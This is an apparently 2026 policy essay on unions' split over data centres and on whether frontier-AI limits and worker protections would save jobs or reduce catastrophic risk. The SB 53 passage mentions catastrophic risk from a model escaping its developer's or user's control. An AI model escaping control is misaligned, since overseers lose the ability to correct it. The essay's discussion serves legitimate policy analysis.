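Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union (OPEIU), answered him in the *Guardian* in September, arguing that unions should unite against building data centres because of the technology the centres make possible. His members do the kind of office work that AI companies most want to automate, and they don't earn wages from the construction. Arthur Wheaton, who directs labour studies at a Cornell University centre in Buffalo, told Bomey that unions will never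 all agree, because "One loses, the other might gain."

Slaiman's argument depends on other states wanting the work, which is becoming less certain. Labor Notes counts five states that have suspended approval of new data centres and 14 more that are considering it, and voters passed 45 of 46 local and state measures to restrict data centres in November 2026. The weakness in Turner's argument is that he asks electricians to give up wages they are earning now to protect office jobs that may disappear later. He would have to offer them something in return, but a union of office workers has no construction contracts to give.

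Members of the construction unions are less united than their officers' agreements suggest. For the Labor Notes article, Keith Brower Brown interviewed members of nine locals that are building data centres, who complained about conditions and the loss of power at work. One union representative on an Amazon project near Silicon Valley described 58-hour weeks in which crews worked on top of each other. Boyd said the sites hired mostly apprentices and lower-paid temporary workers, with almost no fully qualified electricians to train them. Other members feared higher electricity bills or thought the work would turn their neighbours against the union. The magazine sides with union activists against their officers, and people with complaints may have been more willing to talk. Still, these concerns give opponents of data centres a way to approach construction workers.

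Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) argues that public opposition makes the companies need the construction unions' help, so those unions are well placed to demand job protection and a share of the profits for other workers. But they could hardly ask the companies to stop building more capable models, since those models are the reason for the construction.

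### Opponents of data centres, and a union with a foot in each camp

Several unions besides OPEIU want limits. According to Labor Notes, they include the Association of Flight Attendants and National Nurses United, whose reasons are mostly AI-assisted union-busting, surveillance and automation. Teachers, hotel staff and home care workers have joined local coalitions, often because tax breaks for data centres drain public budgets. AFSCME, the main union of local and state government employees, adopted a resolution on data centres at its August convention. Its *Data Centers* (2026) opens with the growth of AI and the huge volumes of water the buildings need. In Portside's *It’s Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), the labour organiser Stephen Lerner called on the whole movement to choose a side.

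None of these reasons concerns extinction, and they would lead to different settlements. A town whose complaint is about water might accept a data centre that recycles it, and teachers might accept one that pays full taxes. National Nurses United has gone further than most by partnering in the October walkout that put extinction first and called for a freeze on AI, though the nurses do not necessarily share the other partners' fears.

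The American Federation of Teachers works with both AI companies and their critics. It supports the Declaration, which includes a prohibition on superintelligence, and its president, Randi Weingarten, appeared with Sanders. It also runs an academy that trains teachers to use AI. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic provided $23 million for the academy, according to Truthout. Weingarten said that training centres run by other unions, such as the carpenters', had inspired it.

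There is a reasonable case for the academy. Teachers will meet AI in their classrooms whatever their union does, and they may be better at spotting its faults if they know how it works. The union could probably campaign for child safety rules without upsetting the academy's funders, some of which have supported such rules themselves. A campaign for a long pause, however, would threaten the companies' main business and therefore the academy's income.

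Other unions have narrower aims. Sean O'Brien, president of the Teamsters, wants to keep driverless taxis and lorries off the roads unless a human safety operator is on board. The rule is meant to save a particular job and would do so directly for as long as it lasted, but it would not apply to the training of frontier models. Wheaton says many unions will support a technology if it comes with training and doesn't replace jobs, but "if it's replacing people, they don't want anything to do with it".

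### The AFL-CIO's resolution and the fight over state laws

The AFL-CIO has to hold all these unions together. It has 65 unions with about 15 million workers, according to Fortune (2026), and the building trades are among its most powerful members. Its June convention passed Resolution 7, which contains both its AI programme and its data centre policy.

Delegates resolved to stop technology billionaires from "recklessly unleashing untested and potentially dangerous technologies". They called unregulated AI a danger to safety, privacy and democracy, and wanted working people to decide "how and whether" companies develop and deploy it. The word "whether" would allow the federation to support a ban on some kinds of AI. But the programme consists of labour rights, rules on AI at work, copyright, training, transparency, and a place for workers in AI research. It does not include licensing, a compute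 threshold, a pause or any other limit on frontier models.

The federation demands that union members in the United States build, operate and maintain data centres, and that owners pay their fair share of taxes and of energy and water costs. It does not ask for a moratorium, and at the same convention Chrissy Lynch, president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, and other leaders opposed the one proposed by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Lynch argued in Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) that "we can build data centers responsibly".

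Mills Rodrigo thinks this division keeps the federation from leading the opposition to data centres. Seven in ten Americans oppose having one in their area. As long as the building trades object, the AFL-CIO can lead that opposition only by overriding some of its strongest members. It would face the same problem with any proposal to slow AI that also slowed construction. A law requiring safety tests, like SB 1047, is easier for the federation to back because electricians can support it without losing work.

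The AFL-CIO does much of its practical work in state legislatures, where Bomey reports that it wants rules to stop AI from surveilling workers or making health care decisions without human oversight. Unions therefore have a strong stake in *federal preemption*, in which a national law overrides state laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt at preemption in a defence bill also failed.

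Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes another proposal, a June 2026 draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The bill would have barred states, for at least three years, from passing new laws on how companies build and train AI. It would also have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to undergo outside audits twice a year. Labour unions and consumer advocates rejected the draft almost unanimously within hours.

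The draft would have left states free to regulate how people use AI and to enforce labour and copyright law, so the AFL-CIO's state proposals on surveillance and health care would probably have survived. Creative workers would have lost more, because the draft would have overridden a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Writers and artists can use those summaries to find out what kind of material a company has taken. The draft would also have replaced the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules.

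Unions and campaigners against catastrophic risk can therefore agree on defending state laws, but not always for the same reasons or on the same terms. A safety campaigner might accept federal preemption of those laws in exchange for strict national audits of frontier models, since a dangerous model trained in Texas threatens California too. A union gains little from such audits and could lose the ability to win protections in the state legislatures where it has the most influence. If Congress offered that exchange, the two groups could end up on opposite sides.

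### Demands and gains compared

In the table, support for SB 1047, the Declaration or the October walkout counts as an endorsement of limits on frontier AI. Opposing data centres is not enough, because unions can oppose them for reasons unrelated to what AI models can do.

| Group | Main demand on AI | Endorsed limits on frontier AI? | What it gains from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAG-AFTRA | Consent and pay for digital replicas | Yes: SB 1047 and the Declaration | Payment for replicas that members agree to |
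| AFL-CIO | Bargaining rights and rules on AI at work | Partly: its Tech Institute supports the Declaration's "spirit" | Union jobs in data centres and their supply chains |
| American Federation of Teachers | Human control and human teachers | Yes: the Declaration | 23 million dollars for its training academy |
| Building trades | More data centres, built by union members | None reported | Construction work and funding for apprenticeships |
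| OPEIU | Limits on data centres, to protect office work | None reported | No gain reported |
| National Nurses United | Limits on data centres, surveillance and automation | Yes: partner in the October walkout | No gain reported |
| United Auto Workers | A fair share of the profits and a 32-hour week | None reported | Shorter hours, if employers share the gains |
| Teamsters | A human safety operator in driverless vehicles | None reported | No gain reported |

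## Would limits on AI development protect jobs?

Limits on frontier AI would save few of the jobs that today's models can already do. Most of the proposed rules govern how a small number of companies train and release their newest models, but people lose jobs when employers use existing models. A lasting pause or ban is a partial exception because it could stop companies from building systems that can do the remaining jobs.

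### How a compute threshold works

Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called *weights*, until the model's output improves. A compute threshold is set as a number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common rule of thumb is to estimate this number as six times the number of weights times the number of word fragments in the training data. For example, an imaginary model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion fragments of training text would need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

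That model would fall under the European rules but not the American ones. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and count later fine-tuning as well as the original training. SB 53 is in force, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models*. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these two laws with a frontier AI law passed in Illinois.

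A developer that crosses the threshold can still train and sell its model but takes on new duties. SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires every developer above the threshold to publish a report on each new model, including its intended uses. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they test for catastrophic risk, how they respond to it, and how they protect model weights from theft. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

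New York's duties are similar, but developers there have 72 hours to report most incidents. Large developers must also file a statement with the state's financial regulator before they develop or operate a frontier model. The statement covers ownership and contact details, not whether the model is safe. European law requires developers above its threshold to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that European disclosures go to regulators, whereas California's go on the developer's website.

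The fines are small for companies of this size. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company in the large-developer tier. New York can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the state's original law allowed ten times as much.

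None of these duties concerns employment. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. Lawfully replacing a million clerks would not meet this definition. SB 53 also uses "deploy" to mean a developer making a model available to others, not an employer giving it someone's work. A developer's report might list customer service among a model's intended uses, and call-centre staff could take that as a warning, but it would give them no rights.

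### Licences and pauses

Licensing adds a government decision. A developer submits a model or a plan to train one, evaluators test it, and a regulator approves it, refuses it or sets conditions. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that OpenAI once openly advocated licensing for powerful models. American states later settled on published safety frameworks instead, but Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act brought licensing back to Congress in December 2026.

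A licence protects jobs only if the regulator can refuse a model for threatening them. Medicines regulators assess whether a drug harms patients and don't refuse one because it would put surgeons out of work. Similarly, an AI licence based on catastrophic risk would not let the regulator refuse a model for replacing workers. Approval might speed up layoffs, because some employers would trust a model more if the government had tested it.

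Congress could let the regulator consider employment too. But the regulator would then have to predict, before anyone had used a general-purpose model, how many jobs the model would destroy in every industry and how many it would create. Regulating particular uses of AI would be easier, but those rules would apply to employers and wouldn't limit AI development.

To enforce a pause on training more capable models, a government would have to define "more capable" (probably by compute or test scores), inspect large data centres, and decide when the pause ends. During the pause, companies could keep selling the models they had already trained, unless the law also banned their sale. Nobody could fully withdraw an *open-weight model*, because its developer has published the weights and people all over the world have copies.

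Lawmakers have deliberately left most of the models that employers use outside these rules. California's legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor of the federal FRONTIER Act, praised the bill in a statement on Capitol Releases for covering only a "handful of companies". An earlier draft left most businesses that use AI outside its direct scope, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026). This is sensible if the aim is to prevent catastrophe, since a small model that answers the phone is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon, but such a model could still replace a receptionist.

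### An illustrative firm with 100 customer-service posts

Suppose a firm employs 100 people to answer customers, at a cost of $4 per enquiry, and will replace them once AI can do the work acceptably for less. The figures are invented.

- Forty people handle routine enquiries, which a model already on sale can do for 50 cents each.
- Thirty handle complicated refunds. The existing model can do these only by checking its work many times, at $10 each, but a more capable model due next year could do them for $1.
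- Thirty handle serious complaints, which no current model does acceptably at any price. A much more capable model could do so in a few years.

| Limit on AI | The 40 routine posts | The other 60 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Go now | The refund posts go next year and the complaints posts a few years later, once developers have published their reports |
| Licence | Go now | The same posts go, but later by the length of each review |
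| Pause | Go now | The refund posts last until existing AI becomes cheap enough; the complaints posts last as long as the pause |
| Data centre moratorium | Go now | Both groups may last longer if a shortage of computing slows new models and keeps prices up |
| Ban on superintelligence | Go now | Both groups go on schedule, unless the ban also stops much weaker systems |

The 40 routine posts would disappear under every rule because the firm can already buy what it needs to replace them. It might eliminate them by leaving vacancies unfilled rather than dismissing anyone.

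A three-month licence review would give the refund staff three more months of wages. If the regulator then refused the new model because it could help hackers, the developer might remove that ability and apply again with a model just as good at refunds. The refusal would protect the staff for longer only if the developer could not separate the two abilities, for example because both depended on planning many steps ahead.

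A data centre moratorium, unlike the other limits, would affect the use of AI as well as its development. Companies need data centres both to train models and to run them for customers, so a shortage should make AI more expensive to use. But the price of a routine enquiry would have to rise from 50 cents to $4 before the firm had a reason to keep its staff. AI companies could also ease the shortage by putting newer chips in existing buildings or renting computing power abroad. The moratorium would slow layoffs more if these companies gave training priority for their scarce chips than if they served paying customers first, in which case it would slow the training of dangerous models but not the layoffs.

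A ban on superintelligence would protect customer service workers least if the government enforced it narrowly, because a system could handle every refund and complaint without coming close to superintelligence. Developers can't predict exactly what a training run will produce, so a careful regulator might stop them well below the legal limit. Even that would protect these jobs only if the regulator stopped developers before they built a model able to do the work.

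### Would AI keep getting cheaper during a pause?

The refund staff keep their jobs during a pause only because the existing model costs too much, and that protection may not last. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, September 2026). At that rate, a refund that costs $10 today would cost 77 cents in a year, even if no model became more capable.

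Some of this fall in price would continue under a pause. AI gets cheaper when developers train small models to match the scores of larger ones, when engineers find ways to run models with less computation, when manufacturers make better chips, and when sellers compete on price. A pause only on more capable models would allow all of this, and developers could use their existing frontier models to teach the smaller ones. A halt to all large training runs would prevent some of the gains from training small models, but it would not stop improvements in chips or software.

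Epoch AI's figure combines these causes, so it doesn't show how much of the fall would continue under the pause. The table shows what would happen to the $10 refund if all, half, a quarter or none of the fall continued. The shares are on a multiplicative scale, so "half" means that two years under the pause would bring the same fall as one year does now.

| Share of the fall that continues | Yearly fall | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
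|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13-fold | $0.77 | $0.06 |
| Half | 3.6-fold | $2.77 | $0.77 |
| A quarter | 1.9-fold | $5.27 | $2.77 |
| None | None | $10.00 | $10.00 |

Even if only a quarter of the fall in AI's cost continued, AI would become cheaper than the $4 clerk after about 17 months. A pause would therefore have to stop nearly all of that fall to protect the refund staff for long.

This calculation probably understates what AI would cost the firm. Benchmark questions are tidier than customers' problems, and the firm also has to connect the model to its records, pay someone to supervise it and compensate customers for its mistakes. Those costs may fall much more slowly than the cost of computing. Lower prices also don't help with complaints that the model can't handle at all. A pause is therefore much better at protecting work that AI can't yet do than work it can do only at a high price.

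### Could a lasting pause cap job losses?

Supporters of a pause can reply that the complaints jobs matter most. Without limits on AI, the firm eventually replaces all 100 people. With a lasting pause, it replaces 40 at once and probably the 30 refund staff within a few years, but it keeps the 30 who handle complaints. No retraining scheme could guarantee that, because a retrained worker might move into another job that AI later learns to do. People who do work that AI can't do also keep some of the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues fear they will lose.

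This reply is persuasive for a lasting pause and for a ban that applies well below superintelligence. It doesn't work for thresholds or licences, which still allow more capable models that pass the safety tests, or for a short pause. The six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute's open letter asked for in 2023 would have delayed more capable models by about six months. Some of that delay might have disappeared once training resumed, because researchers could have kept finding better methods during the pause.

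Even a lasting pause might take years to make a visible difference, because employers adopt AI slowly. They have to rewrite procedures, wait for old contracts to expire and work out who is responsible for mistakes. If models already on sale could do 20 per cent of a country's jobs but employers had replaced only 3 per cent, a pause would leave the other 17 per cent exposed. If employers kept replacing 2 per cent of jobs each year, people who had backed the pause to save their jobs would see layoffs continue at the same rate for another eight and a half years.

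How much the cap protects jobs depends on why employers are slow to adopt AI. If contracts, habits and old software are mostly what delay them, they will eventually adopt today's models, and a pause will not save those jobs. But if they hold back because today's models make too many mistakes, a pause would preserve some of those faults, and many of the 17 per cent might keep their jobs. Both causes probably matter, to degrees that vary by industry. A pause would protect jobs better at a bank with strict rules on errors than at a shop that can tolerate a few wrong answers.

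A pause could also speed up the use of existing models. AI companies would need fewer chips and engineers for training, so they could use the rest to serve customers and adapt old models to particular jobs. Employers who had been waiting for a better model would have less reason to wait. But a pause might deter investors, and companies that now sell AI cheaply in order to grow might have to raise their prices. Faster adoption would probably come first, since the chips and engineers are already there, so a pause might make job losses slightly worse at first and much smaller later.

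### What the 2026 proposals would do

The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan, had the clearest provisions on employment of any federal proposal. Labour unions rejected it, though Trahan said in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that it "protects workers". Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists a requirement to disclose mass layoffs related to AI, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the draft also included provisions from bipartisan bills on AI education and the workforce. Disclosing layoffs would give the public better figures on displacement but would not stop employers from making them.

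In July the sponsors introduced only part of the draft, as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, calls this part the "frontier-oversight core". In the July text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the definitions and the rules on safety frameworks do not mention employment. The bill uses the same 10²⁶ threshold as California and New York but sets its tiers by spending as well as revenue. A large developer has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A very large developer has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Independent organisations licensed by the government would assess whether a very large developer manages catastrophic risk well enough.

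The test these organisations would apply could favour models that replace workers. Under the July text, a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level if a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk that remains. Job losses don't count as a catastrophic risk, but an assessor could reasonably count cheaper services as a benefit. A model that replaced many customer-service workers might therefore pass more easily than an equally dangerous model that replaced none. The official in charge could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so the bill offers no way to cover the smaller models that many employers use.

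*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised version of the FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals and describes the revised version as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, so it would affect jobs in the same way as the licence in the example. The opening of Schiff's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the bill as oversight of the most advanced and dangerous AI *development*. All three would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so states could still pass their own laws on how employers use AI.

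The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican, comes closest to limiting the pace of AI. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models, could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. In the example, such limits could delay the loss of the refund and complaints jobs.

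Its other powers would do little for workers. The sponsors' announcement, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", a phrase unlikely to cover a wave of layoffs. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, so a clerk whose employer replaced her with a model that worked as intended would have no claim. Most of the measures, including the limits on growth, would also take 18 months to start. If Epoch AI's estimate held, the cost of achieving a given benchmark score would fall about 47-fold in that time.

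In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed slowing AI development without a general pause. He wants outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. If a company would otherwise build one such model a year, a 90-day wait would lengthen each cycle from 12 months to about 15. Amodei has warned of office job losses within five years. If those losses kept pace with new models, they would take a little over six years instead. The wait would therefore delay job losses only modestly, though it might give safety researchers valuable time.

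Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a stronger plan in September 2026, which would permanently ban developing superintelligence and pause advanced AI research until the United States has a rigorous safety regime (Phillips, 2026, *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*). The pause would protect the complaints staff while it lasted. Afterwards, companies could again build anything short of superintelligence, including systems able to do those workers' jobs. The plan also calls for international treaties. These matter for employment as well as safety, because without them an American firm could replace its staff with a more capable model from abroad.

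Sanders's proposed data centre moratorium would probably help workers more as a bargaining tool than as a direct limit on AI. On its own, it would not stop the firm from replacing its 40 routine staff, and it would cost construction workers wages that their unions are counting on. But Congress could refuse to lift the moratorium until it had passed protections for people whose employers replace them with AI. AI companies badly want new data centres, so they would have a reason to accept those protections, which would let the 40 keep their jobs or receive compensation.

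## Would protecting workers reduce catastrophic risk?

Most measures that protect workers would do little to reduce catastrophic risk. They slow the use of AI at work or compensate people who lose their jobs, but a company could obey nearly all of them and still train a more dangerous model. Some could help indirectly, by preserving workers' influence or preventing the unrest that mass layoffs might cause. But generous compensation could raise the risk if it ended public opposition to AI and left companies free to move faster.

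### Notice, human review and bargaining

Several states want employers to disclose when AI causes a layoff. California already required employers to give advance notice of mass layoffs, relocations and closures. SB 951, which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, requires those notices to include information about AI if it wholly or substantially caused the displacement, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The law takes effect in July 2027.

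New York's experience suggests that such notices may reveal little. The state added a question about AI to its layoff notices in 2025, and *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that no notice cited AI in the following year. Yet employers across the country blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, and some of those were probably in New York. Connecticut's version took effect in October. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, would make companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor.

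Disclosure doesn't slow AI, but it could matter later, because a tax or benefit tied to AI job losses works only if the government can count them.

Limits on automated management go slightly further. Under California's SB 947, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision with other relevant information. A warehouse manager whose software flags a slow picker would have to look into the case before firing the worker. But the manager could still replace every picker with robots, because the law covers only how employers use AI to judge workers.

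A few laws do reserve the work itself for people. *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) describes one that stops administrators from replacing California State University faculty with AI and another that requires public school employees and contractors to be human.

Bargaining rights could cover many more jobs, because a union can negotiate over any system its employer wants to introduce. The NewsGuild, a journalists' union, is campaigning for a ban on AI-driven layoffs and wage cuts. But the Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* (2026) points out that legal services, finance and office administration are among the sectors most exposed to AI and among the least unionised. And Newsom vetoed a bill that would have given public-sector unions 45 days' notice before an employer bought or introduced AI affecting their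 members.

California's laws are bold by American standards. The Roosevelt Institute counted over 350 bills on AI and work introduced in more than 40 states in 2025. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a May 2026 essay that draws on a collection of state AI bills from the previous three years, calls the labour bills "quite modest and tailored". Most would limit workplace surveillance or automated decisions such as hiring and firing. Democrats mostly wrote bills of that kind, while Republicans preferred to gather data and plan for changes in the workforce. The essay found no state or federal bill that prepared for displacement on the scale AI executives predict, but members of Congress then introduced several between June and October.

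### Taxes, payments and retraining

The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, which three House Democrats introduced in August 2026, would tax large AI companies to pay for jobs in housing, infrastructure and care. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), a company would owe the greater of 2 per cent of the value of its tokens (the small units of data that models process) or 3 per cent of its revenue from AI services. Those rates would apply while unemployment was at or below 5 per cent, and would rise as unemployment rose above that level.

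Representative Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) argues that the tax would save jobs by offsetting the tax advantage companies gain by automating. At the starting rates, it would save very few jobs. In the earlier example of a customer-service firm, a routine enquiry costs 50 cents for AI to answer and $4 for a clerk. If the AI company passed the whole 3 per cent tax on to the firm, the AI's price per enquiry would rise by less than two cents.

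The bill does have one unusual strength. Rules on frontier developers can't recall a model whose weights are already public, but the tax could still reach employers that use such a model to cut their workforce costs.

Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act*, from September, would tax digital advertising, AI use and AI firms' "excess profits". According to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026), the money would fund training and career programmes and raise unemployment benefits to at least 75 per cent of wages for 26 weeks. A separate bill, which Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October, would lengthen benefits instead. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that they could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 per cent.

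Senator Bernie Sanders wants income transfers on a larger scale. Under his June bill, every AI company that sells more than $200 million a year would pay a one-time tax in shares. The government would hold half of each company in a fund, which would pay dividends to the public and support health care, education and housing.

*Wage insurance* tops up the pay of workers who lose their jobs and have to take worse-paid ones, so it would not cover a graduate who has never been hired. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a podcast on technology and policy, Anton Leicht said that governments had tried wage insurance, along with early retirement, for older workers such as steelworkers. He doubted that money alone would do as much for young office workers whose careers never start.

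Many of the bills in Congress would pay for training, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). One, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would give employers a tax credit for 30 per cent of the cost of training staff in subjects such as machine learning and prompt engineering, up to $2,500 per employee a year. This might help those employees keep their jobs, but it would probably also speed up the use of AI, since companies adopt a tool faster when their staff know how to use it.

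### Unemployment insurance run by unions

In *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (2026), political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez proposes a way to compensate workers that would also give them more power. Workers could choose between their state's unemployment fund and one run by a union or another labour organisation certified by the government. Their payroll contributions would go to the fund they chose. If they lost their jobs, it would pay their benefits, help them find work and arrange retraining. Employers, workers and federal subsidies would finance it.

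The funds are meant to bring people into contact with unions. Union membership in the United States has fallen from about a third of the workforce in the mid-20th century to about a tenth, and someone in an office with no union might first encounter one through a fund. The Center for Shared AI Prosperity, which published the proposal, commissioned a poll in which at least half of voters supported the idea after hearing arguments for and against it. Ideally, Congress would pass a law to create the funds.

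Solidarity Insurance might reduce catastrophic risk by countering gradual disempowerment, though it would not slow the training of any model. People who belong to an organisation can bargain and campaign even after they lose a job, and a benefit cheque doesn't help them do that. But a stronger union movement might not use its power against frontier AI. Construction unions use theirs to get data centres built, and Hertel-Fernandez approvingly quotes a labour federation that insisted in the 1950s that it had never "sought to halt technical developments". The funds would also lose payroll contributions as jobs disappeared, just when more people needed benefits, so they would come to depend heavily on the federal subsidy.

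### The measures compared

| Measure | Example and status in late 2026 | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of AI layoffs | California SB 951: signed, in force from July 2027 | Gives information only |
| Limits on automated management | California SB 947: signed | Slows one use of AI slightly |
| Jobs reserved for people | California law on university faculty: signed | Slows deployment |
| Bargaining over deployment | 45 days' notice to California's public-sector unions: vetoed | Would slow deployment |
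| Tax on AI use | AI Tax and Work Protection Act: introduced | Slows deployment slightly; would slow frontier development only at much higher rates |
| Wage insurance | Past schemes for older industrial workers | Compensates |
| Retraining | Gottheimer and Lawler's tax credit: proposed | Compensates; may speed up deployment |
| Income transfers | Sanders's wealth fund: introduced | Compensates; government shareholding could slow or speed up development |
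| Longer unemployment benefits | Wyden's bill: introduced | Compensates |
| Union-run unemployment insurance | Solidarity Insurance: a proposal | Compensates and strengthens unions |

None of the ten measures would reliably slow frontier development. OpenAI has suggested a 32-hour week, a public wealth fund and a tax on robots, and Anthropic has floated compute taxes and assistance for workers displaced by automation. The companies would be unlikely to propose these measures if they expected them to stop their next models.

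Compensating displaced workers could even help AI companies. Leicht told ChinaTalk that governments need to smooth over the disruption so that the economy can become more productive without a revolt by the people it displaces. That aim is reasonable for someone who expects the transition to go well, but a campaigner who expects catastrophe would be helping to remove one of the few political obstacles to the transition. But mass hardship might lead to violence or an authoritarian government instead of careful limits on AI, so withholding help from workers to build support for a pause would be both reckless and cruel.

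### "Politics without Policy"

Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, argues that politicians want to do something about AI job losses but have no good policy to adopt. His essay, subtitled "Politics without Policy", judges an idea by whether it would work and whether a mainstream politician would be happy to introduce it as a bill tomorrow. He thinks the existing ideas fail:

- A universal basic income would give people money but neither purpose nor leverage, and a government could stop paying it once they had lost their leverage.
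- A guaranteed share of computing power would puzzle voters, few of whom think they need one.
- Technology that helps workers instead of replacing them is attractive, but the industry is heading towards agents that work alone.
- Barriers to adoption would slow companies for a while, until they found workarounds or lost business to competitors that used AI freely.

California's ban on replacing university faculty with AI tests the last objection. Leicht expected both parties to avoid plain barriers, Democrats because they don't want to look like technophobes. He was wrong about California, where a Democratic governor signed several. But his economic argument may explain which barriers passed. A public university can't easily lose its students to a cheaper institution staffed by AI, at least while employers value its degrees, whereas a call centre can lose its clients within months. The barriers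 Leicht thought unworkable have become law where competition is weak, and they would be much harder to maintain in the private offices where AI threatens the most jobs.

Leicht's first objection holds up better against Sanders's dividend. The bill, which had no co-sponsors by late September, answers part of his complaint about leverage, because the public would own something and the government would hold voting shares. But a later Congress could still cut the dividend. Leicht also argued in the ChinaTalk interview that a government that depends on income from a few AI developers has a financial reason to make policy in their favour. The dividend could reduce catastrophic risk if the government used its votes to make a company delay a dangerous model, or increase it if the government refused to delay one because millions of voters were expecting their payments.

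Wyden's bill suggests that Leicht's two standards can conflict. Its co-sponsors include the Senate Democratic leader, so mainstream politicians are comfortable with it, perhaps because it extends a familiar programme and doesn't challenge any company's business. It would help people through a year without work, but it does not address occupations that never recover.

Leicht admits he has no complete alternative and suggests combining measures. For example, a law could slow AI adoption in some jobs and fund research into tools that make workers more useful. California's new support for local news works a little like this. It gives outlets a tax credit of $20,000 for each of their first five full-time reporters and less for others, and an outlet that replaces a reporter with AI loses the credit. This makes employing people cheaper without anyone having to decide which uses of AI to forbid.

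### Four measures that might serve both aims

A *tax on AI use* could reduce catastrophic risk by making AI less profitable. Investors who expected lower returns would put less money into training, since research depends, as Sterri and Skjelbred argue, on the prospect of profitable products. But a company with $20 billion in taxable AI revenue would pay only $600 million at Casar's starting rate, and it might pass much of that on to its customers. Because the tax falls mainly on what companies sell, a developer that kept its most capable model for its own researchers would probably owe little on it, even though that model could be its most dangerous.

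A tax on energy or computing power would fit the safety aim better, because training uses both whether or not the company ever sells the model. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) lists a tax on data centres' energy among the ideas circulating in Congress. Such a tax might still be too low to matter, and companies could train abroad. Leicht objects to AI taxes in general because they penalise both firms that dismiss staff and firms that keep all their staff and give them AI tools. He prefers a higher corporate income tax, which would raise money for workers but not specifically address dangerous models.

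*Liability* makes developers pay for the harm their models cause, which gives them a reason to test more carefully and delay a model they don't trust. Workers can already bring similar claims over faulty software. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that courts are letting claims against the vendors of AI hiring systems go forward. But those claims are about the software's wrong decisions, so they wouldn't help most displaced workers, who lose their jobs to software that works. Liability is also weakest against the worst disasters. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and a company can't pay more in damages than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit adds little to its caution about a disaster that would bankrupt it many times over.

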